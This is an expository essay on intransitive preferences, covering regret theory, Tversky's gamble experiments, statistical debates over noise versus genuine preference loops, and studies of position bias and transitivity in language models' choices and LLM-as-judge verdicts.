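In choices between gambles, the possible states of the world can play the part of attributes. A bet on a horse has one payoff if the horse wins and another if it loses, and a person can compare two bets state by state. This is the idea of regret theory, which David Bell, and Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, developed in the early 1980s. When a person chooses x and gets the payoff x_i, they also think of the payoff y_i that the other option would have given them in the same state. A function ψ(x_i, y_i) measures the resulting elation or regret, and the person chooses x over y when its average is positive:

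Σ p_i·ψ(x_i, y_i) > 0,

where p_i is the probability of state i. The elation from getting 8 when the alternative was 4 equals the regret from getting 4 when it was 8, so ψ(x, y) = −ψ(y, x).

The theory usually also assumes regret aversion, meaning that large differences matter disproportionately. For any payoffs x > y > z,

ψ(x, z) > ψ(x, y) + ψ(y, z).

Bikhchandani and Segal (2021), in *Intransitivity in the Small and in the Large*, illustrate the theory with three gambles from an earlier experiment.

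| Gamble | State 1 (30%) | State 2 (30%) | State 3 (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In a numerical example of the loop, payoffs of 0, 4, 8 and 18 have utilities of 0, 4, 7 and 13. A person who maximizes average utility ranks B first with 4.2, then C with 4.0 and A with 3.9. Let ψ be the square of the difference in utility, with a minus sign when the difference is negative.

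- B against A: 0.3 × (−36) + 0.3 × 49 = +3.9, so the person chooses B.
- C against B: 0.3 × (−9) + 0.3 × (−9) + 0.4 × 16 = +1.0, so the person chooses C.
- A against C: 0.3 × 81 + 0.3 × (−16) + 0.4 × (−16) = +13.1, so the person chooses A.

For gambles with this structure, regret aversion allows this loop but rules out its reverse, as Loomes, Starmer and Sugden prove in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods* (1991). We can show this by adding the three totals above and grouping the terms by state. State 1 contributes ψ(18, 4) − ψ(18, 8) − ψ(8, 4), and state 2 contributes ψ(8, 0) − ψ(8, 4) − ψ(4, 0). Regret aversion makes both positive, and the terms for state 3 cancel. The sum is therefore always positive, whereas the reverse loop would require each total to be zero or negative. Regret theory is easier to test than a general claim that people are inconsistent, because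 it predicts the direction of the loop.

The loop also implies that the person's choices conflict with their prices. They prefer A to a sure 4 and a sure 4 to B, so A is worth more than 4 to them and B is worth less. Yet they choose B over A. Loomes and colleagues suggest that this could explain "preference reversals", in which people set a higher price on one gamble but choose the other.

A regret-averse person can even have strict preferences between gambles that offer the same payoffs with the same odds. If the columns of the table of flats are three equally likely states and the ratings are payoffs, then X, Y and Z each give an equal chance of 1, 2 or 3. Any utility function defined on odds and payoffs must therefore give them equal values. But a person who squares the differences will choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

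Bikhchandani and Segal doubt that regret produces loops in important decisions. They find it plausible that the difference between 8 and 0 feels larger than the 8-to-4 and 4-to-0 differences combined, because the small differences may not register. This is much less plausible for 8,000, 4,000 and 0. But they also prove that under the standard theory, if such preferences aren't expected utility, loops occur close to every gamble, whatever its size. Describing someone who loops over small sums but is consistent over large ones therefore requires a different theory, such as one that doesn't average regret in proportion to probability.

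### The general form

All of these rules assign a number to a pair of options instead of to each option. Write v(x, y) for how strongly a person prefers x to y, with negative values when they prefer y. The only requirement is that the function is skew-symmetric, meaning that v(x, y) = −v(y, x). A utility function is the special case

v(x, y) = u(x) − u(y).

If v(x, y) is a difference in utilities, u(x) − u(y), then v(x, y) + v(y, z) must equal v(x, z), so if the first two values are positive, the third is too. Without that restriction, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out, v(x, y) and v(y, z) can both be 1 while v(x, z) is −1. For a finite set of options, some function v fits any pattern of answers, because we can set v to 1 for every preference, −1 for its reverse and 0 for indifference. The general form therefore predicts nothing by itself. The additive difference model and regret theory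 make predictions because they restrict how v depends on attributes or payoffs.

For gambles that run independently of one another, there is a natural way to build v from payoffs. If L(x) is the probability that gamble L pays x, and M(y) the probability that gamble M pays y, then

V(L, M) = Σ L(x)·M(y)·v(x, y),

where the sum runs over all pairs of payoffs. Economists call this skew-symmetric bilinear utility. If v(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), it reduces to the difference between the gambles' expected utilities.

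### Choosing the likelier winner

A very simple version sets v(x, y) to 1 if x is larger than y and to −1 if it is smaller. V(L, M) is then the probability that L beats M minus the probability that M beats L, so a person who follows this rule chooses whichever option is more likely to win. For example, the options could be three dice with each number on two faces. Die A has 2, 4 and 9, die B has 1, 6 and 8, and die C has 3, 5 and 7. Rolling any two of these dice gives one of nine equally likely combinations of numbers.

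| Dice | Wins for the first die's low, middle and high number | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1, 1, 3 | 5 of 9 |
| B against C | 0, 2, 3 | 5 of 9 |
| C against A | 1, 2, 2 | 5 of 9 |

Die A beats die B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. All three dice average 5, so someone who cares about the average would be indifferent between them. The rule loops because it ignores the size of a win. A's 9 counts as one win whether it beats B's 1 or B's 8. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) therefore describes the rule as an extreme case of a non-linear additive difference rule.

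Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybula published the paradox in 1959. If three options have independent payoffs, the probabilities that each beats the next in the loop can't all exceed 61.8%. The limit is higher when the payoffs depend on the same events. If we read the table of flats as payoffs in three equally likely states, Y beats X, Z beats Y and X beats Z, each with probability 2/3.

For some goals, the right choices form a loop. In Butler and Pogrebna's example, a fund manager gives a reward for picking whichever of two portfolios does better over the year. Portfolio A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise. B pays $3 million for certain. C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. A beats B with probability 2/3, and B beats C with probability 2/3. C beats A with probability 5/9, since it wins whenever it pays $5 million and also when it pays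 $2 million and A pays $1 million. Someone who trusted transitivity would pick A over C without checking, and would be less likely to get the reward.

A utility function that assigns 1 to getting the reward and 0 to not getting it explains all of this person's choices, so their preferences over outcomes don't loop. Holding A gives a 2/3 chance of the reward against B but only a 4/9 chance against C, so A is in effect a different prospect in each comparison. But that function rates winning and losing, not the portfolios. An analyst who sees only which portfolio the person picks, and wants a single number for each, will still find a loop.

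### Comparing options or valuing them first

Tversky distinguished two ways of making a choice. A person can combine each option's attributes into an overall value and then compare the values. Or they can compare the options one attribute at a time and then combine the results. The first way can't produce a loop, however complicated the valuation, as long as each option gets the same value in every comparison and there is no noise.

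All the looping procedures above compare options attribute by attribute, and how much an attribute counts depends on the other option. For example, C's IQ doesn't matter when C is compared with B, but it decides the choice between C and A. Comparing by attribute isn't enough to create loops, though. If every φ_i is linear, the person makes the same choices as someone who values each option separately.

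Comparing options one attribute at a time has advantages. Comparing two applicants' intelligence is easier than judging the combined worth of one applicant's intelligence and emotional stability, because it involves only one kind of quantity. If one option is slightly better in every respect, comparing by attribute shows this at once, while separate overall judgements may miss it. People can also cancel differences that are about equal. A buyer may decide that one house's style makes up for the other's location, and then has to consider only whether the larger house is worth the extra money.

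Tversky argued that the way options are presented influences whether people judge each one as a whole or compare them attribute by attribute. In an election campaign, voters are more likely to form an overall judgement of each candidate if the candidates appear separately and each sets out all their views, and more likely to compare by attribute if all the candidates respond to one issue at a time. Presentation also matters when collecting data on preferences. Ratings of one option at a time can always be put in order, even if the same person's choices between pairs would form a loop.

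### When a shortcut is worth it

The standard argument against loops is the money pump. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A should be willing to pay a little to exchange B for A, then A for C, then C for B. They end up with the option they started with and less money. Tversky accepted the argument but doubted that it makes the procedures irrational. A person who uses a shortcut assumes that the world isn't set up to exploit it, and this is usually true. The shortcut may then agree with the person's considered preferences in nearly every choice they actually face, with much less effort.

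Unreliable information is one reason to ignore small differences. Suppose each IQ score contains a normal error with a standard deviation of 3 points, and nothing else is known about the applicants' intelligence. An applicant who scores 3 points higher then has only a 76% chance of being the more intelligent one, compared with 92% for a lead of 6 points. But unreliable scores alone don't justify a rule that produces loops. The case for the threshold also depends on saving effort, because an employer with unlimited time could estimate each applicant's true intelligence from the score, add the value of experience and compare the totals, which would never produce a loop.

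Noise that enters later, while the person is weighing the options, provides a different justification. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues, in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making* (2016), studied selective integration, in which the brain gives less weight to whichever option is worse on the attribute it is processing. *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* explains that a parameter w sets the strength of this suppression. In a simple version, the person multiplies the lower of the two values on each attribute by w, then adds up each option's values.

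With w = 0.5, this process produces a loop among the three flats. Against Y, flat X gets its full 3 for light but only half of its other ratings, for a total of 4.5. Y gets 2 + 3 + 0.5 = 5.5, so Y beats X. Z beats Y and X beats Z by the same scores. With w = 1, no ratings are halved and all three flats score 6.

Suppression helps because it widens the gap between the totals before the later noise is added. Suppose one flat is rated 4 on all three attributes and another is rated 3 on all three, so their totals are 12 and 9. If the comparison of totals has normal noise with a standard deviation of 6, the person chooses the better flat 69% of the time. Halving the lower rating on each attribute changes the totals to 12 and 4.5, and the person then chooses the better flat 89% of the time. However, suppression occasionally causes a systematic mistake. A flat rated 6, 3 and 3 has a higher total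 than one rated 3, 4 and 4 (12 against 11), but a lower total after suppression (9 against 9.5).

Whether suppression helps overall depends on how much late noise there is. Without late noise, adding up the full ratings always finds the flat with the higher sum, so suppression can only do harm. If the noise is in the ratings themselves, suppression can magnify it along with the real differences. Tsetsos and colleagues found that selective integration increased accuracy and earnings when noise corrupted the decision process, and that people with more late noise relied on it more heavily. Summerfield and Tsetsos (2014), in *Do humans make good decisions?*, discuss a related explanation, in which inconsistent choices are a side effect of efficient coding, which processes expected information with higher gain than unexpected information.

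## Whether people really have intransitive preferences

Someone who strictly followed the rules in the last section would choose in a loop every time the same questions came up. Psychologists and economists have argued since 1969 about whether people do this. Nearly all of them accept that choices sometimes loop, but they disagree about whether the underlying preferences loop too or whether noise can explain the experimental results.

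### Five gambles

Tversky designed five gambles to catch people using a lexicographic semiorder, the rule that ignores small differences on the most important attribute.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

People saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in chance were easy to overlook. Tversky expected people to choose the larger prize when two gambles were neighbours in the table, but to choose e over a because they would notice the larger difference in chance.

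Eighteen Harvard undergraduates answered each of these five questions three times in a first session. Tversky kept the eight who fitted the prediction, meaning that they mostly took the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and mostly chose e over a. Someone flipping a coin would pass this screen 16% of the time, so about three of eighteen coin-flippers would have passed. The eight students came back once a week for five weeks and answered all ten pairs 20 times each, with other gambles mixed in to stop them remembering their earlier answers. In each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

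The next table shows how often the first of these students chose the gamble in the row over the gamble in the column.

| | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 75% | 70% | 45% | 15% |
| b | | 85% | 65% | 40% |
| c | | | 80% | 60% |
| d | | | | 85% |

The student usually chose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, but 85% of the time they chose e over a. If we count only majorities, each gamble beats two of the others and loses to two. Five of the ten sets of three gambles form loops, the most possible with five gambles.

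Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the direction Tversky had predicted, and the violations were statistically significant for five of them. In an interview afterwards, one student described the rule almost exactly, saying he or she took the higher prize when the gambles were close and the better chance when they were far apart. The student did not think this could lead to intransitive choices, but was not sure.

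A second experiment used college applicants, described by their percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Fifteen of 36 students passed a similar screen, and Tversky then built a set of five applicants to suit each student's apparent threshold. Based on each student's majority choices over three repetitions, 31% of the sets of three applicants formed loops. The best-fitting choice probabilities without loops would have produced 20%, and the lexicographic semiorder 30%.

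The loops depended heavily on the spacing of the options. Tversky gave 36 new students the screening questions for three different sets of gambles. Thirteen passed with the original set, but only six did when he doubled the steps in the chance of winning, and eight when he cut the steps in the prize to 10 cents. If the students had chosen by coin flip, five or six would have passed.

### The case for noise

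Tversky's test measured how much less likely a student's answers became if the choice probabilities had to satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. He compared the result with a chi-squared distribution, setting its degrees of freedom to the number of pairs that came out on the wrong side of 50%. But weak stochastic transitivity is a set of inequalities, and the number violated by chance varies from sample to sample, so the correct comparison is with a weighted mix of chi-squared distributions. Regenwetter and colleagues report that when Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne made this correction in 1985, only one violation remained significant. They also found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction.

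The argument about these eight students continued after the correction. In 2005 Jay Myung, George Karabatsos and Iverson himself used Bayesian methods to compare several models of the students' choices, and Tversky's account did best. Regenwetter and colleagues reply that the comparison left out the model they favour, a mixture of orderings. Such a mixture can violate weak stochastic transitivity, so they tested the triangle inequality instead, which requires the three choice probabilities around a loop to sum to at most 2.

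Six of the eight students broke this limit somewhere, but only one did so by a statistically significant amount. Significance is hard to reach with only 20 answers per pair. The student in the table chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and e over a 85%. These shares add up to 2.15, which is 0.15 above the limit of 2, but the standard error of the sum is about 0.17, so the excess could easily be luck.

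Regenwetter and colleagues also applied the test to 107 data sets from earlier studies, each pooling the answers of a group of people. Twelve violated the triangle inequalities, four of them significantly. A test at the 5% level should reject about five of 107 true hypotheses by chance, so four rejections are no more than expected.

They then ran Tversky's experiment again with 18 students at the University of Illinois, without any screening. Each student answered every pair 20 times in three sets of five gambles:

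- Tversky's own gambles, with prizes raised to 2007 prices;
- gambles that all had the same average payoff of $8.80, to make the choices harder;
- gambles for goods such as sandwiches, coffees and film rentals.

This gave 54 tests, and two were significant, again about as many as expected by chance. However, both came from the same student, and each had a p-value below 1%. Two such results for one person would be very unlikely by chance, so this student was probably a real exception to the mixture model, although some questions may have been more error-prone than others.

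These results show that a mixture of orderings can explain nearly all the data, which is weaker than showing that people's preferences are transitive. Suppose someone's true preferences always loop, but they mistakenly choose the option they like less on a third of the questions. Their three shares around the loop are then 2/3 each, which add up to exactly 2, so they pass the test however many answers they give. With an error rate of 25%, the sum is 2.25, but with 20 answers per pair this is only one and a half standard errors above the limit of 2. Regenwetter and colleagues estimated that their test detects 77% of violations, but they used choice probabilities drawn at random. These break about three of the twenty inequalities for five gambles on average, so many of the violations are easier to detect than a single modest loop.

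Pooled data are weaker evidence still, because loops in opposite directions can cancel out, as in Birnbaum's example.

Researchers had a similar argument about the loops that regret theory predicts. Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti repeated the experiments of Loomes and colleagues in 1993 and found that transitive preferences with random errors could explain the answers. But as Regenwetter and colleagues point out, this explanation required some error rates above 25%, which is high for such short questions. Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden repeated the experiments in 1998 and, according to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, found the same surplus of loops in one direction. Random errors can also produce such a surplus, so this result doesn't settle the matter either.

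### Asking the same question twice

Butler and Pogrebna designed sets of three gambles for which the likelier-winner rule leads to a loop. In one set, gamble X pays £15, £15 or £3, Y always pays £10, and Z pays £27, £5 or £5, with each payoff equally likely. Someone following the rule picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. People did choose in loops, and in some sets a loop was the most common pattern of answers. But more of the loops ran in the opposite direction (Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z), so the rule can't be the main explanation.

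Birnbaum's true-and-error model can separate such loops from slips. People answer the three questions in a set twice in one session, and real loops should repeat far more often than accidental ones. From how often each of the 64 possible combinations of answers occurs, Birnbaum estimates the share of people who truly hold each of the six orders and two loops, and a slip rate for each question. He then fits the model again with the shares for the two loops set to zero. If the fit becomes much worse, slips alone can't explain the loops.

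When Birnbaum applied this to Butler and Pogrebna's data, 4 of their 11 sets showed significant intransitivity. The estimated share of looping preferences averaged 18% across all 11 sets and 44% in the 4 sets where it was highest.

He then tested those four sets on new people. In one study, 22 people answered each question 60 times, and the estimated share of looping preferences fell to 14%. Seven of the 22 showed loops in at least one set at least some of the time, but only one of them followed the likelier-winner rule.

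In a larger study, also from 2023, 260 undergraduates answered each question four times, twice in each of two blocks. Birnbaum excluded 40 who contradicted themselves too often, although including them made almost no difference. Among the remaining 220, he estimated that only about 3% of preferences were intransitive, with about 1% in the direction of the likelier-winner rule and 2% in the opposite direction.

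This figure is small, but higher than slips alone should produce. If everyone had a transitive order and slipped on 10% of questions, one or two people in 220 would give the same loop twice in a block, and the probability of seeing five or more would be under 2%. Using his estimated slip rates, Birnbaum found more repeated loops than expected in all eight combinations of set and block, and significantly more in at least six. The estimate also stayed at 3% when he allowed, for each question, different slip rates for people who truly prefer X and people who truly prefer Y.

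Part of the fall from 44% to 3% is a selection effect. Birnbaum chose the four sets because they had produced the most loops, so some of their original 44% was probably luck. The original sample of 22 was small, and several people in it began to loop only after many sessions. The larger study also included questions in which one option was plainly better, which may have discouraged people from settling into a fixed rule. Even so, Birnbaum estimated that 4% to 18% of people, depending on the question, truly preferred the worse option, such as a certain $8 over a gamble that paid $10, $9 or $8. In this study, preferring the worse option was more common than having looping preferences.

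### Fast and slow choices

Adding response times to the choice data let Alós-Ferrer and colleagues build a test that works without assumptions about the shape of the noise.

They start with the general function v(x, y), which measures how strongly a person prefers x to y and may produce loops. Each time the person faces the pair, they act on a noisy version of it,

V = v(x, y) + ε,

and choose x if V is positive. The error ε averages zero but can otherwise have almost any distribution, and a different one for every pair. The one further assumption is that people decide faster when V is further from zero. A great deal of evidence supports this, since people reliably take longer over close decisions, whether they are comparing two numbers or choosing between two gambles.

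Now choose any deadline t. The decisions the person makes before t are those in which V is further from zero than some amount s. Those in favour of x have V > s, and those in favour of y have V < −s. Suppose that for every possible deadline, the person chooses x within the deadline at least as often as y. Then V > s is at least as probable as V < −s for every s. The average of V can be written as

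v(x, y) = ∫ [Pr(V > s) − Pr(V < −s)] ds,

with s running from zero to infinity. If the expression in brackets is never negative, v(x, y) can't be negative either, so the person truly finds x at least as good as y. In terms of what an experimenter can observe, the condition is

p(x, y)·F_xy(t) ≥ p(y, x)·F_yx(t) for every t,

where p(x, y) is the share of choices that go to x, and F_xy(t) is the share of those x choices that the person makes within time t. If the inequality is strict for some t, the preference is strict.

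The method can handle the skewed errors that make weak stochastic transitivity an unreliable test. In the earlier example, a person with utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C picks C over A two thirds of the time. The errors that favour A are rarer but much larger, so the person is faster when choosing A. Within a short deadline, the person therefore chooses A more often than C, so the condition for C fails and the method doesn't yield a preference for C.

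The method also covers people whose rankings change. If someone's utilities vary from one occasion to the next, the average difference in utility between two options still equals the difference between their average utilities, so preferences based on these differences can't form a loop. So if all the preferences around a loop pass the test, and at least one is strict, no transitive model in this class can explain them.

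Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two existing experiments with gambles much like Tversky's. In one, by Clintin Davis-Stober and two co-authors, 60 people faced 20 pairs of gambles 12 times under each of four conditions. In the other, by Tobias Kalenscher and four co-authors, 30 people lay in a brain scanner and faced 10 pairs 20 times each. One person in the scanner chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials. They chose the $425 gamble over a 35% chance of $450 in 90% of trials, and the $450 gamble over the $400 gamble in 60%. All three preferences passed the test, so this counts as a confirmed loop. Another person had majorities of 55%, 80% and 60% around a different loop, but one of the three preferences failed the test, so that loop might be noise.

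The next table gives averages across people, taken from the May 2024 version of the paper. A chain is a series of three or more gambles in which the person compares each with the next and the last with the first.

| | 60-person experiment | Scanner experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs for which the test found a preference | 57% | 77% |
| Chains in which it found a preference for every pair | 21% | 54% |
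| Share of those chains that were loops | 19% | 14% |
| Share of all apparent loops that the test confirmed | 19% | 40% |

The 19% and 14% figures are shares of the chains that the test could assess, most of which were transitive. Confirmed loops make up roughly 4% of all chains in the 60-person experiment and 6% to 8% in the scanner experiment. Apparent loops that the test didn't confirm may be due to noise or to intransitive preferences, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound.

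That claim may be too strong, because the theorem is about exact probabilities and the experiments provide only 12 or 20 answers per pair. Someone who is indifferent between x and y might answer at speeds unrelated to which one they pick. If we order their 20 answers from fastest to slowest and keep a running count, there is a 35% chance that one option never falls behind. With 12 answers, the chance is 45%. In all these cases the raw counts satisfy the condition, although the person has no preference. If this happens for all three pairs in a set, the result is a loop a quarter of the time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues smooth the response times and check the condition directly, without a significance test, so some of their confirmed loops are probably sampling error. Even the confirmed loop above depends on a 60% majority, or about 12 answers out of 20, and a fair coin has a one in four chance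 of landing heads at least 12 times in 20 flips.

However, the loops are probably not all due to chance. If people looped mainly because they were close to indifferent, at least one of the choices in each loop should tend to be slow. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues called a choice fast if the person's average time for that pair was below their own median. Near-indifference can't easily explain why 54% of the apparent loops in the 60-person experiment, and 90% in the scanner, consisted entirely of fast choices.

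The most common confirmed loops also follow a pattern. In the scanner, many people repeatedly gave up a little probability for a slightly larger prize, but chose the gamble with the best chance of winning when they compared the two ends of the chain. This is the loop Tversky predicted. In the 60-person experiment, the most frequent loop of three gambles ran in the opposite direction. People twice accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance, and then chose the large prize they had started with. None of the ten most common loops in that experiment came from its second set of gambles, where the prizes were $3 to $5 apart instead of $1.27. Tversky's students had also looped less when the gambles were further apart in their chances of winning.

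### How common loops are, and where they occur

Estimates of how many people have intransitive preferences depend on how the analyst counts. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe two reanalyses of the scanner experiment that reached different totals for the same 30 people. In 2015, Nicholas Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter compared several models and found that one allowing intransitive preferences fitted best for seven people. A fixed order with occasional slips fitted best for eight others, and a mixture of orderings for six. In 2020, Rob Ranyard and three co-authors found that a simplified version of Tversky's additive difference model fitted 14 of the 30 well. Fitting well is a lower standard than fitting best, and a model that allows intransitive preferences may also fit people whose preferences are transitive.

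Loops that a person repeats consistently are much rarer. In Birnbaum's study of 220 people, a loop was the most frequent pattern for eight, and only three of the eight produced it more than 5 times out of 16. The first student in Tversky's study chose the favoured gamble at least 75% of the time at every step of a five-gamble loop, but that student had already passed a screen designed to find such people.

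The best evidence for loops comes from gambles that trade a slightly larger prize against a slightly smaller chance of winning. Mistakes in these choices cost little. Tversky's best and worst gambles differed by 37 cents in average payoff, and neighbouring ones by 12 cents or less. Outside gambling, the survey by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues lists reports of frequent loops in choices between sums of money at different dates, and between products with several attributes, such as sound systems, flights and software packages. It calls the evidence less robust for hypothetical medical treatments and for choices between potential sexual partners.

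How people process the options may explain some of these differences. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) describes violations of transitivity as rare and disputed, and links transitive choices to considering each option as a whole. This fits Tversky's argument that, noise aside, only people who compare options attribute by attribute can choose intransitively. Two-attribute gambles with nearly equal prizes make such comparisons very easy, so intransitivity is probably more common in these experiments than in most everyday choices.

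## Loops and noise in the choices of language models

A language model can answer the same question thousands of times with no memory of its earlier answers, so experimenters don't need to hide repeated questions among others, as Tversky did. But language models have their own sources of inconsistency.

### Sampling, wording and position

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every possible token, and then a program picks one at random, favouring tokens with higher scores. If a question labels its options A and B and the model must answer with one letter, the odds of "A" against "B" are

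e^((s_A − s_B)/τ),

where s_A and s_B are the two logits and τ is the temperature, a setting that the user or developer controls. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that this is exactly a random utility model with extreme-value errors, the kind that leads to Bradley–Terry. Doubling the temperature halves every log odds, just as doubling a person's noise does, although nothing inside the model has changed. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite earlier studies in which models repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

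The match with Bradley–Terry holds only within a single question. The logits belong to the letters "A" and "B" in one particular prompt, so if three prompts compare X with Y, Y with Z, and X with Z, the third logit gap need not equal the sum of the first two. If the gaps favor X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, the model will produce that loop every time at temperature zero. A repeated loop is weaker evidence of intransitive preferences in a model than in a person, because a model at temperature zero will usually repeat its mistakes when it gets the same prompt, while a person's mistakes vary from one trial to the next.

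Bias towards one position is a common mistake of this kind. Suppose a judge picks the first-listed option whenever two options are close, and A, B and C are about equally good. The judge picks A from (A,B), B from (B,C) and C from (C,A), which forms a loop without any randomness. If the last pair had been listed as (A,C), the judge would have picked A, and the answers would have formed the equally spurious ranking A, B, C. Asking about each pair in both orders and averaging gives the correct result, an even split for every pair.

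Language models behave somewhat like this judge. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. Norman and colleagues had 21 models compare chatbot answers in both orders and measured how far each position's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 19 percentage points for Qwen 3 8B, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8 for GPT-5.4, 4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and less than half a point for Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also among the most repeatable judges, so repeating a question in the same order would not have revealed their bias.

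An average close to 50% can hide biases that run in opposite directions on different questions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, which is close to an even split, but 24 of the 29 showed a significant position bias when tested separately. The direction of the bias also depends on the task. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of the same 29 questions. But on a set of text summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), swapping the order affected this model's verdict in 329 comparisons, and it favoured the second position in 273 of them. A correction estimated on one task may therefore make the bias worse on another.

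### How often models loop

In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) gave Tversky-style gambles to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. Five were base models, trained only to continue text, and five were chat or instruct versions, trained further to respond to users. They used five sets of gambles and wrote the chances and prizes in six ways. For each wording, every model chose from each pair of gambles 20 times, ten times in each order.

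The researchers tested weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture of orderings against an unrestricted model. Only 11 of the 600 tests gave substantial evidence of a violation, and ten of those violations were of the mixture. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The wording of the question seems to have mattered, since six of the 11 occurred when it gave chances as percentages and put a dollar sign before the prize.

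However, a model can pass these tests without having any preferences. A model that always answered "Gamble 1" would split every pair 10 to 10, because each gamble comes first half the time. The mixture allows only about 5% of all possible sets of choice probabilities, and even splits are well inside that 5%, so the test would favour the mixture by more than 10 to 1. The test did consistently favour the mixture for the base models, possibly because they had a similar bias towards one position.

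Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo in this role. For each instruction in a standard benchmark, the judge compared three models' answers in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results. They treated averages between 47.5% and 52.5% as ties. They also counted a set as non-transitive if A tied with B and B tied with C but A beat C, which is the pattern of Luce's coffee cups rather than a loop of strict preferences. The table gives the range across four groups of three models.

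| Judge | Non-transitive sets, with ties | Non-transitive sets, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0% to 8.5% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9% to 22.9% | 0.3% to 2.0% |

Most of the failures therefore involved ties. GPT-3.5-Turbo's low rate without ties doesn't make it a good judge, because on more than 96% of instructions at least one of its three verdicts flipped when the order of the answers changed. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, decided the outcome once they had averaged out the position bias. That could explain the low rate, because a judge who always picks the longer answer never loops.

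Position bias also accounts for much of GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitivity. When the three models were closely matched, its verdicts were non-transitive on about 11% of the instructions where swapping the order of the responses changed some verdict, but on only one of the 217 where it changed none. Averaging the verdicts from both orders, instead of using one order at random, cut the rate of non-transitivity by between 17% and 44%. When GPT-4-Turbo reasoned in writing before answering, fewer verdicts changed with the order, but the number of non-transitive cases rose from 23 to 47, even without ties.

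Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026, *LFQA-HP-1M*) tested three judges on long answers to questions, running each comparison three times at temperature 0 and keeping the majority verdict. In sets of three answers where the judge preferred A to B and B to C, the third verdict completed a loop 4.7% of the time for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash. A judge flipping a coin would produce loops in half of these sets, compared with a quarter of all sets. If the answers within each set were in random order, the measured rates correspond to loops in roughly 2%, 4% and 6% of all sets. Swapping the answers' positions lowered the accuracy of Llama-4-Scout and Gemini-2.5-flash by about 2 percentage points and barely affected GPT-4o.

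Newer models can be almost perfectly transitive when the options are simple. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, choose between investments described by their expected return and its standard deviation, and the choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. Moving an option to another position could change how strongly a model favoured it, but this visibly affected choices only when the model was nearly indifferent. Investments described by two numbers are much easier to compare than long answers, so the result may not carry over to models judging such answers.

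### One noisy utility function

These inconsistencies may be noise around a single set of values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked them to choose one from each pair. They generally repeated each prompt ten times at temperature 1, averaged the results over the two orders in which the outcomes could be listed, and fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which every outcome has its own average utility and variance. The probability of a loop among three outcomes fell as models became larger, to below 1% for the largest. They conclude that coherent values emerge as models grow.

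Less noise alone would also reduce loops. For example, with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 under Bradley–Terry, cutting the noise to a third lowers the chance of a loop from 13% to below 0.5%. A weaker position bias has a similar effect, because averaging over the two presentation orders pulls a biased model's choices towards 50%, where loops are most likely. So the trend shows that larger models choose more decisively and follow a consistent ranking, but it doesn't show that smaller models lack one.

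Mazeika and colleagues interpret position bias as the way a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. When GPT-4o chose between a car and $3,000, it picked whichever came first. It picked the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. Across many models, averaging the two orders made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices left out of the fit. That improvement is a good reason to average, but it doesn't show that the model values the car and the $3,000 equally.

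Suppose GPT-4o also picked whichever came first of the car and $3,100, but always preferred $3,100 to $3,000. Then it couldn't be exactly indifferent between the car and each sum, because it prefers one sum to the other. Averaged over both orders, the rates would be 50%, 50% and 100%, as with the child who can't choose between a pony and either of two bicycles. If each pair were asked in only one order, as (car, $3,100), ($3,100, $3,000) and ($3,000, car), the answers would form a loop.

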